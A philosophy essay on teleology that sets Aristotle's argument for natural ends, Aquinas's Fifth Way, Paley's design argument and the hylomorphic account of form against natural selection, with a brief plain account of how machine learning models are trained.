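# Form, Function and Purpose: Aristotelian Ends, Evolutionary Function and the Goals of Machine Learning Systems

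## What it means for a thing to have a purpose of its own

Teleology is the study of purposes, goals and functions, and takes its name from the Greek *telos*, "end". The standard example is the heart, which makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood. Physiologists consider pumping the heart's function and the sound a by-product. William Harvey, the English physician who described the circulation of the blood, wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the arteries.

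Explaining why only the heart's pumping counts as its function is harder than it looks. The pumping and the sound both occur at every beat, and both are useful, since a doctor can learn a good deal by listening to the sound. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, recounts how the philosopher of science Carl Hempel used the example in 1959 to show that "function" cannot simply mean "effect". Hempel proposed that circulation, unlike the sound, secures conditions that an organism needs for its "proper working". That seems right but incomplete, because "proper" needs much the same explanation as "function".

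Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who reworked his philosophy, looked for the source of a living thing's purpose in its form, which makes its parts what they are. Many philosophers of biology now look for it in natural selection. Machine learning systems are a new and difficult case, because people build them for a purpose but don't specify their behavior in advance.

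### Three demands on an account of function

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers usually want an account of function to explain why a part is there, to distinguish its function from accidental benefits, and to allow for malfunction.

The demand that a function explain why a thing is present has caused the most trouble. The fact that hearts pump blood seems to help explain why animals have hearts. Yet a heart must exist before it can pump, and a later effect cannot produce its earlier cause. Tugby, in *Teleology*, replies that a knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, so the function cannot consist in a later event acting on an earlier one. This avoids backward causation but leaves open what does explain the presence of the knife or the heart.

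The answer is easy for the knife, because somebody made it. Cummins thought that such easy cases had misled people about hearts. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright pointer, "because its shadow tells the time" is a good answer, since it gives the maker's reason for putting the pointer there. But if the pointer were a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and local people had told the time by it for centuries, it would have a function that did not explain how it got there. Nobody put hearts in animals for a reason either, so Cummins dropped the demand that a part's function explain why the part is there. On his account, the function helps to explain what the larger system can do. Anyone who keeps that demand must find something in nature that explains the presence of a heart as the maker's reason explains the presence of the pointer. Two candidates are form and natural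 selection.

A thing can be useful by luck. Noses hold up glasses, but few people would call that their function. Similarly, in *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle describes a tripod that falls and lands on its feet. It can then serve as a seat, but it did not fall for the sake of being one.

A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its left and right sides, may circulate too little blood to keep the animal alive. A doctor will say that such a heart is malfunctioning, but will not say this of a kneecap, which circulates no blood at all. The defective heart must therefore still have the function it fails to perform, which is a problem for any view that equates a part's function with what the part can do at present. Cummins rejected this inference and accepted that, on his account, the defective heart lacks the function. Aristotle, by contrast, took deformities in animals to be cases where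 nature misses an end, just as a trained writer makes slips or a doctor pours out the wrong dose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these demands as canonical in the current debate but not universally accepted, so failing to meet one does not by itself refute a theory. Tugby keeps all three and also asks a theory to identify what in the world makes a claim about function true, and to fit, at least roughly, the way scientists and other people use the word "function".

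### The oak and the bed

Aristotle opens the second book of the *Physics* by distinguishing things that exist by nature from things that exist through other causes, such as craft. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, air, fire and water) exist by nature. Each has within itself a source of change and of rest, whether the change is movement, growth or alteration. An acorn in suitable soil grows into an oak, and the oak puts out leaves and stops growing at a certain size, all without a craftsman. A bed, as a bed, has "no innate impulse to change", in the standard translation. If someone drops it, it falls because it is wooden and heavy, as a log would.

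Aristotle requires that the source of change belong to a thing because of what the thing is, not merely happen to lie inside it. When a sick doctor cures himself, the medical skill and the recovering body are in the same man. But being a patient is not what gives him the skill, and most patients lack it.

Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker, argued that a bed's real nature is its wood and that the arrangement of the wood is incidental. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, he reasoned, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Aristotle accepts that beds do not come from beds, but replies that human beings do come from human beings. He concludes that in living things the form reproduces itself and so has the better claim to be their nature.

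The matter and form in that argument belong to Aristotle's larger scheme of four causes. Matter is what a thing consists of, and form is what makes that matter the kind of thing it is. The form of a living thing is more than its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016) points out that a human-shaped statue is not a human being, because it cannot perceive, eat or grow. Aquinas later called the form of a living thing substantial, and an arrangement of things that already exist, such as the shape of a bed, accidental. "Cause" is broader here than in modern English and closer to "explanation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* describes the material cause as what a thing is made out of, the formal cause as what it is, the efficient cause as where the change comes from, and the final cause as what it is for. A house is made of bricks,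 it is a shelter, a builder's skill produced it, and it is for sheltering people and goods. What the house is and what it is for are nearly the same, which Aristotle thought was common. In an oak, the efficient cause coincides with these too. A house is produced by a builder rather than another house, but an oak is produced by another oak with the same form, and the end of its growth is the mature life of an oak.

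### Natural selection and training

According to Charles Darwin's theory, published in 1859, natural selection requires three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and some variations lead their bearers to leave more offspring than others do. Where all three hold, the favourable variations become more common. Suppose that in an idealised population, where each offspring copies a single parent, one animal in a hundred has a heart that pumps slightly better, and these animals therefore leave five per cent more offspring than the rest. After about 95 generations, more than half the population will have the better heart. New variations then arise and the process repeats, so small improvements accumulate into complex organs. This process requires no foresight, but it does link what hearts do to why hearts exist. On the selected-effects view, a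 trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured past instances of it.

A machine learning model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and what it does depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts those numbers to improve a score. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next piece of a text. The model assigns a probability p to the piece that came next, and the score, or loss, is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. If θ is the parameters, L the loss and η the step size, the new value is θ − η∇L(θ). The computer repeats this a very large number of times. In reinforcement learning, another training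 method, the model produces answers or actions, a person or a program gives them a reward, and the adjustments make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. People choose the data, the loss and the reward, but not the individual parameter values, and they usually cannot tell by inspecting those values what the finished model will do.

### Four senses of "intrinsic"

An extrinsic purpose is one that a maker or user gave to a thing, as a carpenter gives one to a bed. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing itself. This distinction is enough for a first contrast between oaks and beds, but "belongs to the thing itself" covers several ideas, and a purpose can be intrinsic in one sense but not another. The following division is a working tool for comparing theories of purpose, not a standard classification.

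- Own source: the purpose arises from the thing's own nature or activity.
- Own benefit: fulfilling the purpose does the thing itself some good.
- Present make-up: the way the thing is now fixes the purpose, so that an exact duplicate would share it.
- Independence of minds: the purpose does not depend on anyone's intentions or interpretation.

The "own source" sense is closest to Aristotle's contrast between nature and craft. It also separates him from Plato, who in the *Timaeus* has a divine craftsman model the living world on eternal Forms, so that the goal of living things lies outside them. The oak, unlike the bed, has its purposes from its own source. The heart is less simple because it is part of an animal, and the nature in question is the animal's. Gelber explains in *Two Ways of Being For an End* that Aristotle still gave the heart a special place. Aristotle saw it as the first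 part to form in the embryo and the source of the animal's development and upkeep.

The origin of a thing's purpose does not determine who benefits from it. Most commentators believe that Aristotle separated a thing's aim from its beneficiary, as medicine aims at health and benefits the patient. Gelber disputes this reading. She thinks he was contrasting what produces an end with what uses it, as a flute teacher produces flute players and a flute player uses flutes. But she agrees that a thing's aim and its beneficiary can differ, and the division made here requires only that. A bed benefits the sleeper, though use wears the bed out. A heart's pumping benefits the whole animal, including the heart muscle, which needs the oxygen that the blood carries. After a transplant, however, a heart that grew in the donor, through the donor's nature, benefits the recipient and not the donor.

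The test for whether a property belongs to a thing's present make-up comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) presents it, a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic ones. Mass is intrinsic by this test, but weight is not, because it depends on what else is nearby. Suppose that a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of a living animal, including its heart. The duplicate heart would pump as well as the original, but it would have no ancestors. It would therefore have no function if a heart's function depends on what selection favoured in the past, but it would have one if a heart's function is what it now contributes to a living body. Even on the second account, a copy of the heart alone on a laboratory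 bench would have no function because it would have no body to contribute to, and in that respect the function of a part is more like weight than mass.

John Searle used the word "intrinsic" for what exists independently of conscious observers. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, quotes him as saying that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". An object has its mass and chemical composition whether or not anyone thinks about it, but it is a screwdriver only because people make it, use it or regard it as one. Searle extended this to hearts, arguing that calling pumping the heart's function presupposes that survival is valuable. Philosophers who explain function by natural selection disagree, since hearts pumped and animals reproduced before there was anyone to value the result. On their view, the heart's function is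 independent of minds but fails the duplicate test because it depends on history. A human plan separates the senses differently. Someone who takes walks to stay healthy has a purpose that arises from his own activity and does him good, but it depends on his intention.

A bed's purpose differs from its capacity to support a sleeper, though the two are easy to confuse. Any duplicate of the bed would have that capacity, whatever its origin. If being for sleeping on were just a matter of having that capacity, the bed's purpose would be intrinsic by the duplicate test, though its source would still be the carpenter and its benefit would still go to the sleeper. Kroes gives a good reason to distinguish the two. A coin can turn a screw because of its physical features, but it is not a screwdriver. Physical features alone cannot separate what an object is for from what else it can do, because the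 object has the features required for both.

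## Aristotle's argument that natural things have ends, and Aquinas's claim that a mind directs them

An oak has a source of growth in itself and a bed does not, but this difference does not show that the oak grows for the sake of anything. Aristotle argues that natural things have ends in *Physics* II.8, part of the same book in which he contrasts nature with craft. He starts with the case against this claim.

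### Rain, teeth and man-faced oxen

Aristotle imagines an opponent who asks why teeth should have a purpose if rain does not. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water, which has to come down. The rain makes corn grow, but it does not fall for that purpose, any more than it falls to rot the grain a farmer has left on the threshing floor. In the same way, front teeth may come up sharp and back teeth broad because their material has to behave that way, and sharp teeth may just happen to tear food and broad ones to grind it.

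The opponent can also explain why animals seem so well equipped. Animals whose parts happened to come together as if for a purpose survived, and the rest perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" of Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, in whose poem stray limbs and heads once joined at random. Empedocles may not have accepted the argument himself. Meyer (1992) explains in *Aristotle, Teleology, and Reduction* that Aristotle conflates the views of several predecessors, including Democritus and Anaxagoras, who held that natural things result from the material elements acting of necessity.

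Adapted slightly from the reconstruction that Scharle (2015) gives in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, Aristotle's reply goes as follows:

1. Useful parts such as teeth come about either by coincidence or for the sake of something.
2. They come about in the same way always or for the most part.
3. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does so always or for the most part.
4. So they do not come about by coincidence, and must come about for the sake of something.
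5. They come about by nature, as the opponent agrees.
6. So some things that come about by nature are for the sake of something.

Aristotle uses the weather to support the link between coincidence and rarity. Nobody in Greece attributes frequent winter rain to chance, but people would if it rained often during the dog days, the hottest weeks of summer.

Chance here covers results that someone might have aimed at but that came about by accident. Such results still have causes. A man goes to the market to sell his olives and runs into someone who owes him money and has it with him. Each had a reason to be there, but neither reason accounts for the meeting. Meyer points out that such a result is fragile, since the creditor would have missed his debtor if he had stopped to talk to a friend on the way. A skilled cook, by contrast, would have made a good dinner from many different sets of ingredients.

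Aristotle thought that some things happen neither by coincidence nor for a purpose. He held that bile, for example, is a necessary by-product of the liver's work. Scharle therefore takes the opening premise to cover only things that already look purposeful, such as teeth. On this reading, the opponent has to show that the appearance is misleading.

The claim about regularity is harder to defend. The opponent believes in an age of ox-men, so he will deny that animals have always had well-arranged teeth. He will accept that they have them now, but deny that present regularity rules out a coincidental origin. John Cooper, a historian of ancient philosophy, concedes that the argument depends on Aristotle's belief that species are eternal. Scharle tries to avoid this dependence by reading Aristotle as appealing to a kind of regularity in which each round leads to the next, as winter rain evaporates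 in summer and falls again the following winter. The opponent agrees that winter rain is no coincidence. He also accepts that the surviving animals breed from seed, generation after generation, so he should agree that their breeding is no coincidence either. If this works, Aristotle does not need eternal species, but his whole argument then depends on coincidence and purpose being the only options.

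Later in the chapter Aristotle adds an argument from craft. Builders lay foundations for the sake of the walls and raise walls for the sake of the roof, and if houses grew by nature they would grow in the same order. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He thinks it absurd to deny a purpose because nobody can see the agent deliberating, since craft involves no deliberation either. These examples show that stages of growth lead to a useful result, but the opponent can accept that and still ask what explains it.

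### What selection with inheritance changes

Meyer argues that the position Aristotle opposes in *Physics* II.8 lacks the reliable inheritance that natural selection requires, although readers sometimes credit Empedocles with an early version of the theory. On Meyer's reading, Aristotle's opponents deny that parents reliably pass on the features of their kind. If anything can come from a given seed, the survival of one well-made ox gives us no reason to expect well-made calves. Aristotle presses this point when he asks whether there were also olive-headed vines. His objection is a good one against a theory that explains organisms as isolated lucky assemblies.

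Adding inheritance makes the opponent's position much stronger. If animals with slightly sharper front teeth eat better and so leave more offspring, natural selection will make such teeth common and keep them common. Each new variation is a coincidence with respect to its usefulness, since whatever altered the tooth did not do so because a sharper tooth would tear better. But the spread of sharp teeth through a large population is not a coincidence in Aristotle's sense, even though nothing in the process aims at them. The spread would have happened with different individuals, in different years and over a range of conditions, whereas the meeting in the market depended on the exact timing of two errands.

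A defender of Aristotle could reply that the teeth are still there because they are useful, and that "for the sake of" means no more than this. Meyer sketches such an explanation on Aristotle's behalf. An animal's parts keep it alive long enough to reproduce, so its offspring would not have had those parts, or existed at all, if the parts had done the parent no good. She admits that Aristotle never says this, and her sketch explains how a species continues, not how it arose. And if "for the sake of" refers only to past benefit, the conclusion is no longer that growth or descent is directed towards anything, though teeth may still have to be due to either coincidence or purpose.

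Ariew, in *Platonic and Aristotelian Roots of Teleological Arguments in Cosmology and Biology*, reads Aristotle as inferring that natural things have ends because ends explain the facts better than coincidence does. Such an inference is only as good as the set of alternatives considered, and Aristotle's set lacked Darwin's theory of natural selection. Much of his case still survives. Coincidence is a poor explanation of why useful parts recur, and a better explanation includes what the parts do for the animal. Darwin himself continued to use the language of final causes. Natural selection is also compatible with the facts about individual development on which Aristotle often relied, such as that an acorn develops by ordered stages into an oak and sometimes fails to.

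### Hypothetical necessity

Aristotle accepts that materials behave as they must, and in the next chapter, *Physics* II.9, he asks what kind of necessity they contribute. He compares his opponents to someone who thinks that a wall arises because heavy stones sink to the bottom, lighter earth settles above them and wood, the lightest, ends up on top. The wall could not exist without materials of those weights, but it exists because people built it to shelter and protect things.

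His other example is a saw. A saw is for cutting wood, and nothing soft will cut wood, so a saw must be made of something hard, which for Aristotle meant iron. This necessity is hypothetical because it depends on the end. Iron is needed if there is to be sawing, but the presence of iron does not make a saw necessary, since iron can lie in the ground or become a cooking pot. Aristotle contrasts this with geometry, where the starting point makes the result necessary. Given what a straight line is, the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles.

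Ariew applies the same reasoning to eyelids. If an animal's eyes are to be protected in this way, it needs flaps of skin or something similar, and not just any material will do. To reason this way is to assume an end and work out what it requires, which does not prove that eyes or saws have ends. Biologists can therefore use this reasoning whether they trace the end to form or to selection, and someone who accepts no natural ends can still say what an animal needs in order to see.

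### Can matter do all the work?

The iron in a saw is hard by its own nature, not because anyone wants to saw. This raises the question of whether an embryo's development would still have an end if its material elements were enough by themselves to produce the animal. Aristotle's readers have given opposite answers.

Allan Gotthelf argued in an influential 1976 paper that, for Aristotle, an embryo has an irreducible potential for the form of its kind. The potentials of earth, air, fire and water do not add up to it. An end is what such a potential is for. Part of the evidence is that Aristotle denies both that fire is the cause of growth and that heat and cold make the parts of animals.

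Meyer replies that these passages deny something narrower. Aristotle distinguishes a cause that explains a result from one that merely brings it about. A cook who aims only at pleasure may happen to produce a healthy meal, but the skill of cookery explains only why the food tastes good. Similarly, the elements in an embryo might be enough to produce its teeth without explaining why animals of that kind reliably grow them. The parent explains this, because it passes on its form over a wide range of circumstances. On this reading, an end requires a stable pattern of that sort, which can exist even if matter fully causes each result.

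If chemistry is enough to produce an animal from an embryo, as biologists now assume, then Aristotle was wrong about embryos on Gotthelf's reading, but not necessarily on Meyer's. Meyer's reading fits *Physics* II.8 better. Aristotle first contrasts purpose with necessity there, but as he restates the opponent's view he speaks of coincidence instead, and his final version doesn't mention necessity. The remarks about fire and growth are less decisive because both readings can accommodate them.

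Meyer also thinks the dispute is about what exists as well as how to explain it. Aristotle's opponents held that only the elements exist in their own right and that an animal is just an arrangement of them. An animal would then be like the meeting in the market, which was nothing more than two men's errands, so there would be nothing for a purpose to belong to.

### Does rain have an end?

One of Aristotle's own examples is a problem for his argument. He says that frequent rain in winter is not a coincidence. If coincidence and purpose are the only options, winter rain must fall for a purpose, but his opponent had offered rain as an obvious case of change without a purpose.

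Ariew holds what he considers the mainstream view, that Aristotle agrees with the opponent that rain does not fall for the sake of the crops, and that only living things and their parts have natural ends. David Furley argued in 1985 that Aristotle rejects purely material explanations even for rain, and that winter rain does fall for the sake of the crops. David Sedley, drawing also on the *Politics*, went further and read Aristotle as holding that lower things exist for the sake of higher ones, with human beings at the top. Scharle objects that an opponent who has just used rain and corn as his model of coincidence would not change his mind on being told that the rain falls in winter.

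Scharle herself thinks winter rain has an end unrelated to corn. On her view, the summer sun draws vapour up, and the water falls back to its natural place when the sun withdraws. This yearly cycle imitates the circular motion of the heavens, which imitates the eternal activity of the prime mover, Aristotle's first source of all motion. Summer storms, she holds, belong to no such cycle and have no end. Mariska Leunissen has objected that the sun's withdrawal causes the rain, but the sun does not withdraw in order to make it rain. Scharle answers that in *Physics* II.8 Aristotle sets out to show only that nature is for an end, not that it is always a producing cause acting for one. Her reading makes the chapter consistent, but it relies heavily on other works, especially the *Meteorology* and the *Metaphysics*.

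These readings differ about whom an end has to benefit. If rain falls for the crops, a natural thing can have an end that does not benefit it. Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, defends a middle position in which fulfilling a thing's own nature is the central case of natural purpose, but not the only one. Most people today will agree with Aristotle's opponent that rain has no purpose. Winter rain would then be regular and not a coincidence, yet have no purpose, so the inference from regularity to purpose fails even without appealing to Darwin.

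### The archer and the arrow

Aquinas took over Aristotle's argument and drew a conclusion from it that Aristotle had not. It is the last of the five arguments for God's existence in his *Summa Theologiae*, and readers know it as the Fifth Way. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, sets out its premises, which come to this:

1. Natural bodies that lack intelligence always or usually act in the same way, and so as to obtain what is best.
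2. So they reach their ends by a tendency and not by chance.
3. What lacks intelligence does not tend to an end unless someone with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
4. So an intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and this being we call God.

In the older English translation, which appears in the Thomistic Institute's *How St. Thomas Proves God's Existence from the Rational Order in Nature*, natural bodies reach their end "designedly", which makes Aquinas seem to assume a designer halfway through his argument. The Latin is *ex intentione*, which Weigel translates as "by a tendency".

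The argument is very compressed. Weigel notes that Aquinas gives no reason here for thinking that an end requires a mind. Even if every natural thing has something that directs it, it does not follow that one being directs them all, just as the arrows in a target may have come from several archers. Elsewhere Aquinas argues that things with contrary natures would not form a single order unless a single governor ordered them.

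Owens (2020), in *Aquinas' Fifth Way*, tries to supply the missing reason why ends require a mind. He distinguishes a goal from a mere outcome. A volcano may regularly throw up a beautifully patterned cloud of ash without aiming at the pattern. An archer who waits until after the shot to name the target is not aiming at anything either. A goal must be in place beforehand, as a standard that the action can meet or miss. The oak does not yet exist while the acorn is growing, so Aquinas reasons that if the oak is a goal, some mind must already have an idea of it.

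Aristotle instead held that the form the acorn will take on already exists in the parent tree, and no mind has to think of it. He says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would turn into a ship by nature. Aquinas accepts the comparison but thinks that such timber would need explaining. In his commentary on the *Physics* he calls nature a kind of divine art within things, as if a shipwright could give planks the power to assemble themselves. Owens sees a tension with Aristotle, since this view brings nature closer to craft than Aristotle wanted. Owens adds that Aristotle's god has no knowledge of living things and no interest in them. A modern biologist would partly side with Aristotle, because the DNA in an acorn, which is not a mind, is in place before the tree grows and does much to determine what sort of tree it will be.

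Natural selection is a further difficulty for the Fifth Way if the argument depends on how well plants and animals are equipped. One possible defence comes from George, who argues in *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design?* that Aquinas allowed living things to result from chance at one level and from purpose at another, so a new species could arise through chance events and still belong to God's plan. This makes evolution compatible with the Fifth Way's conclusion but does not help to prove it.

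The other defence widens the premise. Weigel thinks that Aquinas probably meant all natural bodies, including stones that fall and fire that rises. Natural selection cannot explain these tendencies, because it depends on bodies that already behave regularly. On this reading, however, "end" and "best" mean much less. Aquinas counts any state that a thing actually reaches as good to some degree. Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), a defence of Aristotelian philosophy of nature, says that the phosphorus in a match head is directed towards flame and heat. But burning does the phosphorus no good, and someone who thinks that it merely has a power to burn will not accept that it has a goal.

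### Whether an end that God directs is a thing's own

The comparison with an archer suggests that natural things have no ends of their own, since an arrow does not seek the target and would lie on the ground if left alone. Aquinas answers this problem later in the *Summa*, in *Question 103. The government of things in general*. He says that what creatures receive from God is their nature, whereas what human beings add to natural things is "somewhat violent", meaning imposed from outside, against or beyond what the thing would do by itself.

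Owens illustrates the difference with Modestine, the donkey Robert Louis Stevenson bought to carry his bedding through the south of France. Carrying the bedding was Stevenson's purpose, and Modestine resisted it. Eating, drinking and staying alive were ends she had simply as a donkey, and Stevenson could make her carry his things only by exploiting those ends. On Aquinas's account, God's direction is the source of the donkey's own ends, rather than another purpose imposed on her from outside.

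Feser makes the same point with a liana vine. Vines tend by nature to take in water and grow, but they serve as a hammock only if someone like Tarzan ties them together. The immediate source of the vine's natural tendencies is its substantial form, and God is their ultimate source because God causes a thing with that form to exist. Thomists usually reply that God does not impose an end on finished material, because without those tendencies there would be no vine to direct.

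We can test the reply by imagining that the director is gone. If Tarzan forgets about the hammock, the vines remain, and any he has not cut go on living by their own nature. Aquinas thinks that if God withdrew, the vine would cease to exist, rather than remain as a vine without a purpose. So there is no stage at which a vine is complete but has yet to be given an end.

Whether a vine's ends are its own still depends on the sense of "own". They arise from the vine's own nature, even if that nature has a further source. They also belong to its present make-up, since an exact duplicate would have the same form and so the same tendencies. Feser says that we can discover them by examining the vine, without asking what God had in mind. They are only partly for the vine's own benefit, since Aquinas holds that each creature exists for its own activity and perfection, but also that lower creatures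 exist for higher ones and that the whole universe has its end outside itself, in God. The vine's ends do not depend on any human purpose, but if the Fifth Way is sound they depend on a divine one, and so are not independent of all minds.

### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English clergyman, published the best-known argument from design in 1802. He wrote that if he found a watch on a heath, he would infer a maker, because its parts fit together to tell the time and would be useless if they were arranged differently. He argued that the parts of eyes and other organs fit together in the same way to a greater degree, so they too must have had a maker. Paley also imagined a watch that produced other watches, and held that this would only increase our admiration for the first watch's designer.

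Thomists such as Feser object that Paley treats an animal as if it were a machine. A watchmaker arranges brass and steel, which have natures of their own, for a purpose foreign to them. The watch has only an accidental form, and its end comes from outside. Aquinas's God, by contrast, gives existence to a thing that tends towards its end by being what it is. Feser adds that further premises are needed to get from natural ends to God. Newton, in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, concludes that criticisms of design arguments usually do not apply to the Fifth Way. That conclusion is fair for criticisms that attack the comparison with a machine, or that offer selection as another way to assemble complicated parts.

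Other followers of Aquinas think that this contrast goes too far. In *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Feser*, George argues that Feser overlooks striking similarities with Paley, and that he undermines the Fifth Way by making it depend entirely on ends being intrinsic. Her second objection points to a real difficulty, because the more completely a vine's nature accounts for its ends, the less obvious it is that a mind must direct them. But if a mind is indispensable, the vine's ends begin to look as if they come from outside it, as the arrow's do.

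The texts partly support George. In Question 103 Aquinas says that the order of nature is a sign that it is governed, just as someone who walks into a well-ordered house infers the intention of whoever arranged it. This inference from an artifact is very close to Paley's. Both men also believed that God created the world's materials as well as ordering them. They differ over what a living thing is. Paley's argument treats an animal's organs as arrangements of parts, like the works of a watch, whereas for Aquinas a vine is a single thing whose tendencies come with its nature.

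## Why Aristotle and Aquinas put form before parts

The claim that a vine is a single thing needs a defence. Aristotle argued that some wholes are more than their parts. Aquinas went further and held that the parts of a living thing owe their existence and nature to the form of the whole.

### The syllable and its letters

In the last chapter of Book Z of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle asks why certain bricks and stones are a house, or why a certain body is a man. He wants to know what makes matter into a definite thing, and he uses the syllable "ba" to work out his answer.

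Aristotle argues that the syllable ba is not the same thing as the letters b and a, because the letters still exist when they are separated but the syllable does not. Likewise, flesh is not the same thing as the fire and earth that he thought it contained. The syllable must therefore involve something besides its letters. If this extra factor is another element, x, then b, a and x could also exist without the syllable, so a further factor is needed to explain the difference, and so on without end. If the extra factor instead consists of elements, there must be several of them, because a factor made of only one would simply be that element. But several elements can lie in a heap, so something must unite them, and the regress starts again. Aristotle concludes that the extra factor is the cause that makes the letters a syllable, not another element, and he identifies it with the form.

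Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the form a part of the thing. Kathrin Koslicki thinks it does. She argues that a statue is not just its bronze, because the bronze can survive melting and the statue cannot. If the bronze is only part of the statue, the statue must have some other part, and that part is its form. In *Objects as Structured Wholes* she builds on this argument a general theory of ordinary objects that uses a single relation of part to whole. Rotkale (2018), in *The Form is Not a Proper Part in Aristotle's Metaphysics Z.17, 1041b11–33*, replies that counting a syllable's form alongside its letters is a category mistake, like counting the bowler, the catcher and the team spirit in a cricket match. Rotkale allows that the form may count as a part if we divide the syllable into matter and form, but not if we divide it into letters. On either reading, the form is not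 another ingredient of the same sort as the others.

So far, Aristotle has given a good reason to think that a whole has a form as well as ingredients, but no reason to think that the ingredients depend on the form. The letter b is the same letter whether or not an a follows it, and bricks are already bricks before anyone builds with them.

### Fingers and acute angles

Aristotle takes up that dependence in chapter 10 of the same book, where he asks whether parts come before wholes. He answers that it depends on the part. We define a syllable by its letters, so the letters come first. But we define an acute angle as one smaller than a right angle, so the right angle comes first in definition, even though an acute angle can be part of it. A finger is like the acute angle, because to define it we have to mention the body it belongs to and what it does there.

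Aristotle calls the form of a living thing its "soul", meaning its capacity to live in the way characteristic of its kind, so plants have souls too. He holds that an animal's soul comes before its organs, because each organ is what it is by virtue of what it does in the animal's life. He makes an exception for whichever part is the primary seat of the soul, "perhaps the heart or the brain", which comes neither before nor after the whole animal.

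He concludes from this that a dead finger is a finger in name only, as a painted eye is an eye in name only. Scholars call this the homonymy principle, because homonyms share a name but not a definition. Austin (2020), in *Contemporary Hylomorphisms*, explains it by what a thing can do. Nothing in even a perfectly preserved dead fox can carry on a fox's way of life. Austin contrasts this with a timber yard, which contains plenty of material that could be a house but is not one. He thinks nothing could be a turtle without already being one. An egg is not a counterexample, because its contents have to turn into different parts before there is a turtle.

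We can accept all this about definitions and still doubt that anything goes out of existence when a finger dies. By definition a husband is married, so a man stops being a husband when his marriage ends, but he still exists. Perhaps "finger" works like "husband", and the same lump of flesh and bone is first a finger and then no longer one. To rule this out, Aristotle needs to show that no lump of flesh and bone existed in its own right while the animal was alive. Aquinas argues for this.

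### One form in every part

The argument appears in Aquinas's discussion of soul and body in the *Summa*, and goes roughly as follows:

1. An accidental form makes an existing thing be a certain way, as heat makes water hot. A substantial form makes a thing exist in the first place.
2. Suppose that an animal's body were already an actual thing, through a substantial form of its own, before it had a soul.
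3. The soul would then only modify something that already existed, so it would be an accidental form, like heat.
4. In that case nothing would begin to exist when an animal came to life, and nothing would cease to exist when it died. Both events would be mere alterations.
5. But an animal does begin to exist, and does cease to exist.
6. So its soul is a substantial form, and it has no other.

If the soul does not join a body that already exists, it must be the form of something that is not yet a thing of any kind, which Aquinas calls prime matter. Prime matter is only the potential to be some material thing or other, and it never exists without a form. Rooney (2023), in *The Problem of Thomistic Parts*, warns against imagining it as featureless clay, because clay has a form of its own.

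Scholars dispute whether Aristotle believed in prime matter. He thought that water, which is cold and wet, can turn into air, which is hot and wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional reading is that something must persist through such a change, and that it can have no fixed character of its own if it can become any of the elements. Other scholars reply that the change may simply start from the water, with nothing persisting through it.

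Aquinas next claims that the soul is present in every part of the body. The soul is a substantial form, which makes the whole thing exist, parts included, so it has to be the form of each part too. The form of a house, by contrast, only orders the bricks and doesn't make them exist. Aquinas adds that the soul is in each part by its essence but not by all its powers, since sight is in the eye and hearing is in the ear. A part of an animal is not itself an animal, because the soul is the form of the whole body first, and of a part only because the part serves the whole.

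Bread and water therefore can't remain bread and water inside an animal, since each would then have a substantial form of its own. The Persian philosopher Avicenna had held that the elements survive intact in a compound. Aquinas objects that intact elements would have to sit side by side in different places, so the compound would only look mixed. Averroes, writing in Muslim Spain, had proposed that the elements have weak forms that can blend by degrees, but Aquinas thinks that a thing either is fire or is not. He holds that the elements remain "by power". Their qualities combine into a middle quality, somewhat as hot and cold water make warm, and this quality retains something of what each element could do. The soul does what the lesser forms would have done, just as a pentagon contains a four-sided figure without having a second shape.

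### Statues, saws and bread

Bronze is Aquinas's standard example of the opposite case. It exists before a sculptor shapes it and doesn't need that shape to exist, so the shape of a statue is an accidental form. In *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, Marmodoro and Page (2016) say the difference is that an artisan starts with matter that is already a complete thing. The form of a saw requires iron but doesn't make the iron hard. An animal's form, by contrast, "descends" into its matter, as they put it, because growth and digestion turn foreign material into flesh, blood and bone of the right kind. Goyette, in *St. Thomas on Substantial Unity against the Pluriformists*, similarly contrasts a plant, which produces most of its roots, stems and leaves from within, with a ship, whose builders make its parts separately and then join them.

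The ability to do what its parts cannot is not enough to distinguish a living thing from an artifact. Eleonore Stump, a leading interpreter of Aquinas, has proposed roughly this test, but Marmodoro and Page object that a compass or a computer would pass it. On their reading, these are still artifacts because the form of the whole does not make the metal or silicon what it is. By the same reasoning, an AI system would also be an artifact.

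Aquinas allowed that some things people make have substantial forms. He thought that a baker's oven could give flour and water a new substantial form, and that people could produce frogs and snakes by art, using nature's own powers. Marmodoro and Page respond that bread is a "deficient" substance. Its form is present throughout, since every bit of bread is bread, but the baker, not the form, is responsible for its coming to be. A thing can therefore pass a test based on where its form is present and fail one based on its origin. If a frog made by art were exactly like a frog from a pond, its form would be present throughout in just the same way, and only its origin would make it deficient. Its purposes would then be intrinsic in the sense that they belong to its present make-up, whatever their source.

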